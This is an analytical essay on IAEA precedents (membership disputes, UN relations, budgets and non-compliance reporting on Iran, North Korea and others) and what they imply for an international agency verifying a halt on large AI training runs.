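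Suspension also needed a two-thirds majority in the General Conference. By that September there were hints that South Africa might join the NPT, and the Conference postponed the decision for a year. It was still postponing it in 1990. South Africa joined the treaty in July 1991 without having lost its membership rights.

Western governments had argued that suspension would undermine their efforts to bring South Africa into the NPT. South Africa later joined, but this doesn't prove them right, since the end of the Cold War and the approaching end of apartheid gave it other reasons to do so. But the Agency had very good access afterward. South Africa offered inspectors entry "any place, any time", and after President de Klerk disclosed in 1993 that the country had built and dismantled six nuclear warheads, inspectors could check the facilities involved.

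A halt agency could face a similar choice if the Assembly wanted to exclude a state with a large AI industry. Excluding the state might express disapproval, but it could also end the agency's inspections of that state's chips. If the agency only had to consider the Assembly's request, it could keep inspecting.

### Israel after the attack on Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had built for Iraq south of Baghdad. Iraq was a party to the NPT, and the reactor was under the Agency's safeguards. The Board and the Director General regarded the raid as an attack on the safeguards system as well as on Iraq.

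The Board acted before the Security Council. It adopted its resolution on 12 June and asked the Director General to send it urgently to the Council, as the IAEA's *Telegram Dated 12 June 1981 from the Director-General* (1981) shows. The Council voted on 19 June, with all fifteen members in favor, according to the UN Security Council's voting record, *Security Council resolution 487 (1981)*. In the preamble to *Resolution 487 (1981)*, the UN Security Council took note of the Board's decision. Fischer reverses this order by dating the Council's condemnation to 8 June.

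In resolution 487 the Council condemned the attack and called on Israel to place its nuclear facilities under safeguards, but it did not ask the Agency to punish Israel. The Board had already asked the General Conference to consider suspending Israel's rights of membership. In September 1981 the Conference stopped all technical assistance to Israel and decided to consider suspension a year later if Israel had not complied with the resolution. Nothing in the resolution required the Agency's members to tie suspension to compliance with it.

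Israel did not comply. By September 1982 its occupation of southern Lebanon had further angered the Arab states, but they could not get the two-thirds majority needed for suspension. They tried instead to have the Conference reject the Israeli delegation's credentials, which required only a simple majority. Iraq proposed an amendment to do this, and the vote was tied.

The Conference's president, Siazon of the Philippines, announced that the amendment had failed. Madagascar's delegate then said he had been present but had not been counted. On the advice of the Agency's chief legal officer, Siazon accepted his vote. The United States appealed against the ruling and lost by three votes. The amendment then passed by one vote and the amended resolution by two. The American and British delegations walked out, and most other Western delegations soon followed.

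The vote had little effect on Israel, because the credentials covered only that session, which ended within about an hour. It affected the Agency much more, because the United States, its largest contributor, stopped taking part and said it would reassess its support. Hans Blix, the Director General, wrote to the Board's members on 14 October that Israel remained a full participant in the Agency. The United States returned in February 1983, after negotiations over a further statement by Blix.

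No UN resolution had called for the rejection of Israel's credentials. The Americans were worried that the General Assembly, which was about to meet, might copy the Agency. Both houses of the US Congress had already called for the US to boycott, and withhold contributions from, any UN body that suspended Israel or rejected its credentials. In this dispute, losing US money and support was a greater risk to the Agency than breaching Article V.

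### Taiwan's reactors and its chip plants

The dispute over China matters most of the three for AI, because of Taiwan's chip industry. An article in Defense One (2020) traced Taiwan's exclusion from the IAEA to the UN decision of 1971 and argued for admitting it, partly because of its "stellar non-proliferation credentials". That praise was too generous, because Taiwan secretly researched nuclear weapons until the United States forced it to stop in 1988. That research also shows why the Agency needed inspectors there whether or not Taiwan was a member.

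A copy of Article V would not stop a halt agency from admitting Taiwan, since the agency could consider resolution 2758 and decline to apply it, but a promise to follow UN decisions on representation would rule out Taiwan's membership. In practice, Beijing's opposition would probably matter more than either clause. Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China the first seats on the halt's governing council, and they expect to add states with particular leverage over AI development. Few places have more of that leverage than Taiwan, but China would already be on the council when the question of admitting Taiwan arose.

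The IAEA separated inspection from membership. Taiwan ratified the NPT in January 1970, though most governments now disregard the ratification. The Agency's staff were negotiating a safeguards agreement with Taipei when the Board recognized Beijing, and they had to break off the talks. But Fischer writes that withdrawing the inspectors would not have served the Agency, Beijing or the NPT's other parties.

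The Agency therefore continued to inspect under an older agreement with the United States and the Republic of China. By an informal understanding, this agreement stayed in force and covered all nuclear plants and material on the island. Beijing tacitly agreed. In 1972 the Agency ended its technical cooperation projects and research support in Taiwan, so Taiwan lost the main benefits of membership.

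The United States supplied Taiwan with nuclear technology and fuel and could insist on inspections in return, so inspectors could check Taiwan's reactors without settling its legal status.

The existing arrangement could not cover chip plants, because the Agency's mandate is limited to nuclear energy. But a halt agency could use the same method if its founding treaty allowed it to inspect at the request of non-members and their suppliers. The United States and the Netherlands would have the necessary leverage, because TSMC depends on American equipment and Dutch machines from ASML, and the two governments could make further exports conditional on inspection. China would have a reason to accept this, since uncounted Taiwanese chips could let others evade a halt that China was observing.

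Counting chips would be harder than checking reactors in one respect. Reactor fuel stays in place for months or years, whereas a chip plant ships its products continuously and may make both AI chips and phone processors. Inspectors would have to identify the AI chips and follow them through packaging and export. Most of these chips leave Taiwan, so inspectors would lose track of them at the port if the agreement covered only the island. Scher and colleagues propose tracking new chips partly to prevent smuggling.

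Taiwan might also object to bearing much of the inspection burden without a vote. West Germany and Italy made a related complaint in the late 1960s, when they expected the NPT to place their entire nuclear industries under safeguards. Each argued that this entitled it to a permanent seat on the Board, and the members amended the Statute to create more such seats. Taiwan could not gain a seat this way, so its three-way agreement would have to protect it instead, for example by letting it refuse individual inspectors and by setting a fixed procedure for complaints. An informal understanding like the one of 1971 would be a weak basis for inspecting the island's most valuable industry.

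### Shared staff rules and a separate budget

The Agency and the UN are more closely tied on personnel than on policy. In Article XVIII of their relationship agreement, they agree to develop common employment standards as far as feasible, so that they do not compete for staff. They also agree to exchange personnel without loss of seniority or pension rights and to cooperate in running a common pension fund. The Agency joined the UN's staff pension fund under a separate agreement.

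These terms would help a halt agency recruit experienced inspectors and administrators from other international bodies. They would be less useful for hiring AI engineers, whom private companies pay far more than the United Nations does. The words "to the extent feasible" leave some room for higher salaries, but the drafters should write an explicit exception for engineers, because the agency could not verify a training run without them.

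The Agency's finances are more clearly separate from the UN's. Its members pay their assessed contributions directly to it. The General Assembly's recommendations may concern matters such as how the Agency buys services, but not how many inspections it pays for. The UN's advisory committee on budgets met at the Agency's headquarters in May 1971 and reviewed how the Agency coordinated its work with other bodies.

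The separation has been incomplete in technical assistance. The IAEA expected $6.72 million for this work in 1972, nearly half of it ($3.32 million) from the United Nations Development Programme. When the Programme sharply cut its funds for regional projects, the Agency had to pay for all but one of that year's training courses from its own program. Voluntary contributions were unreliable too. From 1961 to 1972, pledges never exceeded 86 percent of the target and in one year came to only 64 percent.

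The UN's cash crisis of 2025–26 arose mainly because member states, above all the United States, paid their contributions late or not at all. The Agency's separate budget protected it from the direct effects, since the UN could not use the Agency's contributions to cover its own shortfall. A subsidiary organ funded from the UN's regular budget would have had to share in the cuts. But a separate budget could not protect the Agency if the same states also fell behind on their payments to it.

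It does not guarantee enough money for inspections either. All five nuclear-weapon states eventually offered some or all of their civilian plants for safeguards, but Fischer writes that the Agency could afford to inspect only a handful of them. A halt agency could not save money this way, because the United States and China would have many of the chips it most needed to monitor.

Under the IAEA's Statute, the General Conference must follow the UN's principles when it divides the budget among members. The UN's scale for 2025–27 assigns 22 percent to the United States and about 20 percent to China. If a halt agency used the same scale, these two states would provide more than two-fifths of its income, and either could put inspections at risk by withholding its share. The drafters could reduce this risk by having members prepay the first year or two of inspections into a reserve that no single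 government could block.

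## The duty to report non-compliance

Article V of the relationship agreement lets the Agency decide how to respond to a UN resolution, but under Article III.2 it "shall report" every case of non-compliance, as Article XII.C of the Statute uses that term, to both the Security Council and the General Assembly. In practice, the Board of Governors has used discretion. It has reported some breaches within weeks, waited months to report Iran, and made no finding of non-compliance for breaches by South Korea and Egypt.

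### From the inspectors to the Security Council

Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute sets out the procedure that leads to a report.

| Step | Wording of Article XII.C | What someone must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors to Director General | Inspectors "shall report any non-compliance" | Whether they have found a breach or an accounting error |
| Director General to Board | "shall thereupon transmit the report" | Nothing, on the wording; in practice, whether to settle the matter with the state first |
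| The Board's finding | "any non-compliance which it finds to have occurred" | Whether non-compliance occurred |
| Call to remedy | The Board "shall call upon" the state to remedy it "forthwith" | Nothing more |
| Report to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly | The Board "shall report the non-compliance" | When to send the report |

Article XII.C of the Statute uses "shall" for every step except the finding of non-compliance, which it mentions only in a subordinate clause. The call to remedy and the report both depend on that finding. Once the Board has made a finding, it must report, but the article sets no deadline. The General Conference approves most of the Agency's reports to the United Nations, but the Statute exempts those under Article XII.C, so the Conference cannot hold them up.

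The Statute does not define non-compliance. Fisher and Mayhew (2023) write that questions have arisen since safeguards began about how severe a violation must be to count, and how much discretion the Director General has over forwarding an inspector's report. The drafters were thinking of projects that the Agency would supply, which is why the article on non-compliance uses the term "recipient State". Governments later read it as covering all safeguards agreements.

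Paragraph 19 of the standard safeguards agreement under the NPT adds a different test. The Board may report a state if it finds that the Agency "is not able to verify" that no nuclear material has gone into weapons, so inspectors don't have to prove that any did. But the paragraph uses "may" where the Statute uses "shall", and the Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board.

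*Proliferation Alert!* (Findlay 2015) describes the steps a case goes through before it reaches the Board. Inspectors first try to resolve a discrepancy on the spot. If they can't, the case goes to the head of the Department of Safeguards, who decides whether it is credible enough to take to the Director General. In North Korea's case, inspectors initially found a 60-gram difference between the nuclear material they discovered and the amount the country had reported. The Agency normally treated only differences above 100 grams as discrepancies. One inspector, Olli Heinonen, wanted to pursue the matter because he strongly suspected that there was more undeclared material. The staff told the Director General only after considerable debate.

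The Director General may then try to settle the matter privately, by calling in the ambassador or visiting the country's capital. This avoids embarrassing the state if the breach was innocent, or the Agency if the inspectors were wrong. Article XII.C does not provide for this private step, but the Agency's legal office concluded in 2003 that the Director General could decide whether and when to report non-compliance to the Board, according to Findlay (2016), in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*. The Board's own rules of procedure also leave reporting largely to the Director General's discretion (Carnegie Endowment, 2011).

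### Why Article III.2 does not name the Board

The committee that negotiated the relationship agreement spent little time on this duty. According to the United Nations minutes of 29 May 1957, Bernardes of Brazil proposed that Article III.2 end with the words "in accordance with the principles of its Statute". Turpin of France explained that the aim was to avoid specifying which organ of the Agency should take the initiative in reporting. He said it might be the General Conference or the Board, as in Article XII.C. Hammarskjöld regarded this as an internal matter for the Preparatory Commission, and the committee approved the article.

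The final text of Article III.2 refers to Article XII.C, which sets out the Board's role, but it still places the duty to report on "the Agency". The United Nations is therefore entitled to a report but has no say in how the Agency prepares it. Because the article also adopts the Statute's meaning of non-compliance, the United Nations would have little basis for demanding a report if the Board made no finding. The article makes the Agency answerable to the United Nations for a duty it already owed its members, without making that duty stricter.

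A halt agency's agreement with the United Nations could, for the same reason, not specify which of the agency's organs reports non-compliance. The agency's founding treaty would have to name it, because otherwise the director and the governing council might each wait for the other to act.

### Notifying the Council without a finding

Under the looser duty in Article III.1(b), the Agency must send reports to the Security Council "when appropriate" and notify it whenever the Agency's work raises questions "within the competence of the Council", which in practice means threats to peace and security. The Agency can do this without finding a state in non-compliance, calling for a remedy or telling the General Assembly.

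Findlay suggests that the corresponding article of the Statute could be used if the safeguards system broke down, if a state left the NPT to acquire nuclear weapons, or if the Agency strongly suspected a state but lacked conclusive evidence. The Board's message to the Council after the 1981 attack on Osirak also fits this duty, since it concerned an air raid on a safeguarded reactor rather than a breach by the inspected state.

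The Statute exempts only Article XII.C reports from approval by the General Conference, which normally meets once a year. On a strict reading, a formal report under the looser duty in Article III.1(b) could therefore wait months, although a simple notification would not have to. A halt agency's treaty should exempt both kinds of report. If a large shipment of AI chips disappeared and nobody knew which country had it, there would be no state to find in non-compliance, but the Security Council would still need to know within days.

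### The dispute over the Board's discretion

Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the Department of Safeguards, wants the Board to have less room for political judgment. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009), he argues that failing to declare nuclear material that belongs under safeguards cannot be a minor technical mistake. He considers it non-compliance if it lasted a long time or the state concealed it deliberately, whatever word the Director General uses. He accepts that the Board need not make a formal finding in every case. But because the Board must report non-compliance, its silence about one state can suggest that similar breaches by others are acceptable.

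He therefore proposes treating any report from the Director General on a particular state's safeguards problems as a report of non-compliance, or as an update on an earlier case, unless the report explicitly says otherwise. An international commission on nuclear disarmament took a related view in December 2009, that the Agency should apply essentially technical criteria and leave the political consequences to the Security Council.

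Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the Agency, defends the Board in the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible*. In his account, the Board has mainly asked whether a breach has implications for international peace and security, a question that requires political judgment. It has looked for links to the production of fissile material, concealment and deliberate evasion, and signs that a state wanted the capacity to make nuclear weapons. It has not demanded proof, and grounds for suspicion have sometimes been enough.

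Jenkins also thinks a precise definition of non-compliance would be risky. No committee could anticipate every case, and a majority of the Board could refuse to report a dangerous breach because it fell outside the definition. He would rather have the Board use its past decisions as something like case law, though he acknowledges that this approach is weakened because the Board does not explicitly state its reasons.

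The two sides disagree about whether non-compliance is a fact the Board recognizes or a status it confers, and Article XII.C supports both readings. Inspectors must report "any non-compliance" before the Board has considered the matter, so there the word describes a fact. But the Board acts on non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred", and "the non-compliance" it must report is the one it has just found. The Board's reporting duty therefore fits better with non-compliance as a status, but this does not entitle the Board to withhold a finding for any reason it likes.

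### South Korea, Egypt, Romania and Libya

The Board handled these cases quite differently from each other and from Iran's. The votes below are for, against and abstaining.

| State | Finding of non-compliance | Report to the Security Council |
|---|---|---|
| Romania | 17 June 1992, without a vote | July 1992, for information |
| Libya | 10 March 2004, without a vote | Requested in the same resolution, for information |
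| South Korea | None; chair's conclusion of 26 November 2004 | None |
| Egypt | None; chair's conclusion in early 2005 | None |
| Iran | 24 September 2005, by 22–1–12 | 4 February 2006, by 27–3–5 |
| Iran | 12 June 2025, by 19–3–11 | 9 September 2026, by 23–3–8 |

South Korea told the Agency in 2004 that its scientists had carried out undeclared experiments, including uranium enrichment and plutonium separation. In his report, the Director General called the failure to declare them a matter of "serious concern". The Board shared the concern but adopted no resolution. It noted that the quantities were not significant, that South Korea had cooperated, and that nothing suggested the experiments had continued. It also accepted the government's assurance that the scientists had acted without its knowledge.

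Goldschmidt thinks politics influenced this decision too. South Korea was taking part in talks on North Korea's nuclear program, and the Board had not yet found Iran in non-compliance for much more serious violations. South Korean officials had also at first appeared to try to hide past failures. Even Jenkins, who thinks later events supported the Board's view of the danger, writes that a formal finding and report would have helped the system.

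Egypt's case is harder to defend. According to the Director General's report of February 2005, Egypt had failed to declare uranium and thorium, two facilities, and experiments in which scientists irradiated and dissolved these materials. The undeclared items included 67 kilograms of imported uranium tetrafluoride and fuel rods containing uranium enriched to 10 percent. Egypt said it had been unclear about its obligations for small amounts used in research. Some of the work was decades old, and scientists had published some of it.

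Goldschmidt rejects these excuses. Some of the irradiation took place between 1990 and 2003, and if publication excused a failure to declare, any state could publish something about a secret experiment and later call the omission an oversight. He agrees that there was no sign of military involvement or of a policy of concealment. Probably none of the failures alone would have justified a special report to the Board, but together, over so many years, they did. The Agency's annual reports then stopped mentioning the case, although its inspectors had not finished checking Egypt's declarations. In a later commentary, Goldschmidt (2009) warned that this reluctance to report endangered the Agency's credibility.

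The IAEA reported Romania's breach even though it involved very little plutonium. In April 1992 Romania's new government asked for an inspection and revealed that the country had secretly separated 100 milligrams in 1985, under Ceaușescu. The Agency treats eight kilograms, 80,000 times that amount, as roughly enough for a bomb. Hans Blix, the Director General, reported the breach orally to the Board on 16 June. The next day the Board's chair cited Article XII.C and asked him to inform the Security Council and the General Assembly "for information purposes".

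Libya's breach was much more serious. In December 2003 the country admitted that it had worked for years on a secret nuclear weapons program. In March 2004 the Board found Libya in non-compliance but commended it for the steps it was taking to correct this. The Board reported the matter to the Security Council, again for information only, and the Council welcomed Libya's cooperation.

The seriousness of the violation and the state's cooperation cannot explain all these decisions. South Korea and Romania both came forward themselves, and both cases involved small amounts of nuclear material. But Romania's new leaders wanted to expose what the old regime had done, whereas South Korea campaigned against being reported. Findlay cites Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor, who thought the Romanians wanted to discredit Ceaușescu further. The Board seems to have found it easier to report a government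 that did not object.

The Romanian and Libyan reports also support Goldschmidt's case because they show that the Board can comply with Article XII.C without asking for punishment. It could have reported South Korea and Egypt in the same way.

### Iran, 2003 to 2006

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. ElBaradei visited Iran the following February and gave the Board his first written report on 6 June 2003, describing Iran's failures to declare material and facilities. The United States was already pressing for a finding of non-compliance, but Britain, France and Germany wanted to negotiate. On 21 October their foreign ministers got Iran to agree to suspend enrichment and accept more intrusive inspections.

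ElBaradei's report of 10 November referred to "breaches" of Iran's "obligation to comply" and avoided the term "non-compliance". According to Findlay, he avoided it so that the Americans could not use his wording to trigger a report to the Security Council. The legal office had told him that the terms meant the same thing and that he could use either. On 26 November the Board used ElBaradei's language and did not report Iran.

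The delay brought some benefits. In December 2003 Iran signed an Additional Protocol, an agreement on wider inspections, and it suspended some of its work. But in August 2005 it resumed converting uranium into the feed material for enrichment. In September the Board found Iran in non-compliance, 22 months after ElBaradei reported breaches. The Board said it would decide later when to make the report that Article XII.C required and what to include in it.

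The Board reported Iran on 4 February 2006, 133 days after the finding. Two days later Iran stopped voluntarily applying the Additional Protocol, and inspectors lost the wider access the Protocol had given them. This supports the argument that the Agency can lose information by reporting a state, at least when the state has granted more access than it had to. Jenkins says the Board put off the report to keep up the pressure on Iran, and that almost all Board members had been content with the 2003 decision not to make a finding.

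ElBaradei's choice of words also let Iran claim later that the February 2006 decision had no legal basis, because the inspectors had never concluded that there was non-compliance. Goldschmidt calls this wrong and points out that the report on Libya did not contain the word "non-compliance" either. But he thinks the Agency's inconsistent language and its leniency toward South Korea and Egypt made the confusion worse. A halt agency's treaty could prevent this argument by stating that a report does not have to contain any particular word.

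In its next case against Iran, the Board again found non-compliance first and reported it later. It made the finding on 12 June 2025, but reporting the breach to the Security Council took a separate resolution, as Reuters' *UN watchdog's board finds Iran in 'non-compliance' with its nuclear obligations* (2026) explained. The Board adopted that resolution almost fifteen months later. The United States, Britain, France and Germany sponsored it, and it also endorsed a diplomatic settlement, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). Tehran again rejected the resolution's legal basis.

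In both cases, more Board members voted for the report than had voted for the finding, by five the first time and four the second. Delay may help the Board build a larger majority, but the increases could also be due to events between the votes, including Iran's reopening of its enrichment plant in January 2006 and the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025.

### Reporting a breach of an AI halt

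A training threshold would give a halt agency's inspectors a clearer test of non-compliance than the IAEA has. Whether a state has diverted nuclear material depends partly on what it does with the material, which the IAEA may not be able to find out. Under the MIRI draft, a training run above 10^24 FLOP is a breach whatever the developer intended. A government could not excuse the run by saying it hadn't known, as South Korea did about its undeclared nuclear experiments.

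Inspectors would still have to measure the run, and they might have only indirect evidence. Suppose they find that a developer used 1,000 H100 chips for 30 days. At full rated speed, the chips would have performed about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. But training runs often achieve only 30 to 50 percent of that speed, which gives a range of about 7.8 × 10^23 to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The run could therefore have been below or above the limit.

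A halt agency could deal with this by adopting the "not able to verify" test from nuclear safeguards agreements. It would treat a training run as reportable if it could not verify that the run stayed below the threshold. The developer could respond by opening its training logs. This would put the burden of proof on the party with the best evidence, and a developer could not gain by destroying its records.

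Banned research would be harder to define than diversion. The MIRI draft restricts work on more efficient training methods, but a technique for running existing models more efficiently may also make training more efficient. No number separates permitted work from forbidden work, so someone would have to consider its purpose and likely effect. Doing the work openly would not excuse it either, because a published method could help every developer who wanted to evade the threshold, not just one laboratory.

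The Agency's experience suggests that whether an automatic duty to report would help depends on which step is automatic. Article XII.C already obliges the Board to report after a finding, which gave governments that opposed a report a reason to prevent the finding. In 2003 ElBaradei came under this pressure and chose his words with the Board's next step in mind. This is good evidence that an automatic duty can deter findings, although Romania and Libya show that it does not always do so.

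Goldschmidt anticipated a similar objection to his default rule, that officials might avoid special reports and mention serious breaches only in the annual safeguards report, which the public cannot see in full. He thought this unlikely because officials would not risk covering up what might turn out to be signs of a secret program, and because the Board could always soften its response. The first reason is stronger, since a Director General cannot be sure that the Board will be lenient.

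A halt agency could reduce the problem by sending the Security Council its measurement before its governing council reached a verdict. After the five days that the MIRI draft gives an accused state to respond, the director would send the FLOP estimate, the margin of error and the state's answer to all members and to the Security Council. The governing council could stop this only by a recorded vote. This rule might not have changed the outcome for Iran in 2003, when most of the Board wanted to wait. But to avoid reporting South Korea and Egypt, governments would have had to vote openly against it instead of endorsing a chair's conclusion.

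Prompt reporting matters more for AI than it did for Iran. In the 133 days between the Board's 2005 finding and its report, 1,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed could perform about 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is more than four times the proposed limit and slightly more than the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1.

A mistaken report could also do great harm. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the day after the Board's finding in June 2025. The timing does not prove that the finding caused the attack, but the MIRI draft would itself allow states to attack a facility as a last resort. Iran also used the episode to accuse the Agency of "double standards" (Alvira, 2026, *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*). A halt agency should therefore include a margin of error with every estimate and settle its calculation method before a dispute begins, so that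 nobody can adjust the method to suit the accused.

Automatic reporting would work badly for banned research because the inspectors would have no measurement to send. The governing council would instead have to judge each case, much as Jenkins wants the Board to do. The treaty could set the council a deadline of perhaps thirty days and require written reasons for every decision, including decisions not to report. Researchers would then know which kinds of work the council had treated as forbidden, and an accused state could check whether the council had excused others for the same thing.

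## What the Security Council did with the reports

The relationship agreement obliges the Agency to report non-compliance, but it does not oblige the Security Council to respond. According to Findlay, the Council can ignore the report, issue a presidential statement, or adopt a resolution with or without the binding force of Chapter VII. A presidential statement records a view the Council's members share but is not binding.

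The table covers the six main reports of non-compliance. It leaves out Romania and Libya, which the Board reported for information only, and the follow-up reports on Iraq in September 1991 and North Korea in June 1994. Votes are listed in the order for, against, abstaining. Numbers in brackets are days since the finding, and "first action" means the first presidential statement or resolution.

| State | Finding | Decision to report | Council's first action | First Chapter VII sanctions |
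|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 18 July 1991, by 31–1–3 | Same day | 15 August 1991 (28) | In force since August 1990 |
| North Korea | 1 April 1993, by 28–2–4 | Same day | 8 April 1993 (7) | 14 October 2006 (4,944) |
| North Korea | 12 February 2003, by 31–0–2 | Same day | 15 July 2006 (1,249) | 14 October 2006 (1,340) |
| Iran | 24 September 2005, by 22–1–12 | 4 February 2006 (133) | 29 March 2006 (186) | 23 December 2006 (455) |
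| Syria | 9 June 2011, by 17–6–11 | Same day | None | None |
| Iran | 12 June 2025, by 19–3–11 | 9 September 2026 (454) | None by 13 November 2026 (519) | None since the report; older sanctions returned on 27 September 2025 (107) |

Findlay gives 15 July as the date of the finding on Iraq, but the Board document he cites is dated 18 July. Security Council Report, an independent organization that follows the Council's work, also lists it under 18 July.

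In every case except Iran's, the Board decided to report to the Security Council on the same day it made its finding. In those cases, the long delays came after the report had reached the Council.

### Iraq in 1991

The Council had acted on Iraq well before the Board did. It imposed broad trade sanctions in August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. In April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven Iraqi forces out, the Council set ceasefire terms in resolution 687 that required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs and its longer-range missiles. Inspectors had not yet found a breach of Iraq's safeguards agreement, so the Council relied on information from member states.

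The Security Council gave the nuclear inspections to Hans Blix, the Director General, rather than to the Agency as a whole. Iraq had a seat on the Agency's Board at the time, and the United States worried that Iraq and its supporters there would obstruct decisions.

The Board took up the case anyway, because Iraq's safeguards agreement was with the Agency. Blix sent the Council a report that described evidence of secret nuclear work without judging whether Iraq had complied. In a separate report to the Board, he concluded that Iraq had not. Seventeen states, including all five permanent members of the Council, sponsored the Board's resolution, and only Iraq voted against it. Four weeks later, in resolution 707, the Council condemned the breach the Board had found and demanded full disclosure and unrestricted access.

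By then the war had interrupted Iraq's program and destroyed part of it, and the inspectors went on to dismantle much of the rest. Little of this was due to the Board's report, since the sanctions, the order to disarm and the inspections were in place before the Board voted.

The Council found the case much harder to end than to start. It closed the Agency's special mandate in June 2007 without declaring that Iraq was back in compliance. It lifted the sanctions related to these weapons only in December 2010, nine months after the Agency's Director General, Yukiya Amano, wrote to it about Iraq's "excellent cooperation". According to Findlay, the Agency's legal adviser told American officials in 2009 that there was no set procedure for closing a non-compliance case. A halt agency's treaty should include such a procedure, because a government has less reason to cooperate if nobody has the authority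 to clear it.

### North Korea, 1993 to 2006

North Korea's first declaration left out some of its plutonium production, and by February 1993 inspectors' samples contradicted its account. Blix wanted to inspect two suspected waste sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. At a closed meeting on 22 February, the Board saw American satellite images of a trench leading to an underground tank, which Findlay describes as the first use of American intelligence before the Board. North Korea's ambassador called the images fake. The Board backed the inspection, and on 12 March North Korea announced it would leave the NPT.

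China and Libya voted against the finding of non-compliance. Blix reported it to the Council on 6 April, and two days later the Council issued a mild statement that expressed concern and encouraged the Agency to continue its work. In May the Council adopted resolution 825, which "called upon" North Korea to comply but did not demand it because of Chinese opposition. The General Assembly urged cooperation in November by 140 votes to 1, with nine abstentions, but it had no power to enforce it.

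In June 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its Yongbyon reactor in a way that kept the Agency from checking how much plutonium the reactor had made. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council again and cut off all technical assistance except medical projects. North Korea left the Agency three days later. It had already said it would treat UN sanctions as an act of war, and the United States turned from seeking sanctions to direct negotiations.

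Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its main plutonium facilities in return for fuel oil and a promise of two new reactors. The Agency monitored the freeze, which lasted about eight years, but never found out how much plutonium the country had produced earlier. The Council had not compelled North Korea to accept the freeze or the monitoring. The Agency's reports to the Council helped create the crisis that led to the deal, though the threat of war probably mattered more.

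The deal broke down after the United States announced in October 2002 that North Korea had admitted to having a uranium enrichment program. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced its final withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003. In February the Board found it in further non-compliance, with no votes against and only Russia and Cuba abstaining, but the Council's members could not agree on what to do. Six governments, including North Korea's, began separate talks that August.

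In July 2006, after North Korea tested missiles, the Council told states to stop missile-related trade with it, without invoking Chapter VII. North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October, and the Council imposed sanctions five days later, more than thirteen years after the Board's first finding. North Korea allowed inspectors to monitor a new freeze at Yongbyon from 2007 but expelled them again in 2009. Because the Council imposed sanctions only after the nuclear test, it had to try to take nuclear weapons away from a country that already had them, and it has not succeeded.

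### Iran, 2006 to 2015

Russia and China voted for the Board's report on Iran in February 2006, after the Western powers had agreed that the Council would not act before March. On 29 March the Council asked Iran to suspend enrichment. Iran announced in April that it had enriched uranium to the level used in power reactors. On 31 July, 177 days after the report, the Council made the suspension mandatory in resolution 1696, its first binding measure on Iran.

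Iran refused, and on 23 December the Council banned trade that could help Iran's enrichment and missile programs and froze the assets of people and companies involved in them. Iran was then operating two test groups of 164 centrifuges each, the machines that enrich uranium. It could enrich uranium but was far from having the capacity to make enough for a weapon, so the Council acted at a much earlier stage than it had with North Korea.

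The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) counts six Council resolutions that required Iran to address concerns about its program. Four of them, adopted between 2006 and 2010, imposed or tightened sanctions. Iran kept installing centrifuges despite the sanctions and had installed about 19,000 by late 2013, though the sanctions may have slowed this growth by making parts harder to buy.

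In 2015 Iran agreed to remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges, give up most of its enriched uranium and give inspectors wider access in exchange for sanctions relief. This was the best result that followed any of the six reports without a war. UN sanctions contributed, partly by giving other governments legal grounds for their own measures, but American and European restrictions on oil sales and banking did more economic damage. The deal also let Iran keep enriching uranium, which the Council had ordered it to stop. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran then exceeded the deal's limits, enriching some uranium to 60 percent from 2021.

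### Syria in 2011

Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in the Syrian desert in September 2007. Syria cleared the ruins and put up a new building on the site. The following April, the United States published intelligence that the destroyed building had been a nuclear reactor, which Syria denied. Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found uranium particles, but Syria refused them further access.

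According to the Carnegie Endowment (2011), Amano was willing to agree that the building had been a reactor after he compared the American findings, mainly high-resolution aerial photographs, with public evidence. The Board found Syria in non-compliance on 9 June 2011. Russia and China were among the six states that voted against the finding. The Council discussed the report behind closed doors on 14 July and adopted nothing.

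The reactor had been in ruins for almost four years by then, so several governments saw no urgent threat. The Council was already divided over the Syrian government's violence against protesters, which made it harder to agree on anything else about the country.

### Iran from the strikes of June 2025

The finding of 12 June 2025 concerned Iran's failure to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. On the same day Iran told the Agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit it the next day, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). Israel attacked before they could. The United States soon joined in, and the strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known enrichment plants.

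All the Agency's inspectors had left Iran by the end of June, and Iran suspended cooperation. By November they had returned to several undamaged sites (Qazinform, *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran*), but not to the bombed ones. A second war began on 28 February 2026, with further attacks on nuclear facilities.

The Agency also lost track of Iran's most sensitive material. It estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that this would be enough for ten nuclear weapons by the Agency's measure if Iran enriched it further. The Agency believes that more than 200 kilograms survived at one site, but it has not been able to check.

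The Board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council in September 2025, November 2025 and March 2026, according to the ABP Live commentary *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). In June 2026 the Board told Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding of non-compliance to June 2026, but the Board's September resolution dates it to June 2025. The Board took 454 days to get from this finding to the report, almost exactly as long as the Board and the Council together had taken to get from the first finding on Iran to sanctions.

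Russia, China and Niger voted against the 9 September resolution referring Iran to the Security Council. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, called the resolution "an exercise in futility" in an AFP story published by Khaleej Times, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). He expected Russia and China to block Western pressure at the Council.

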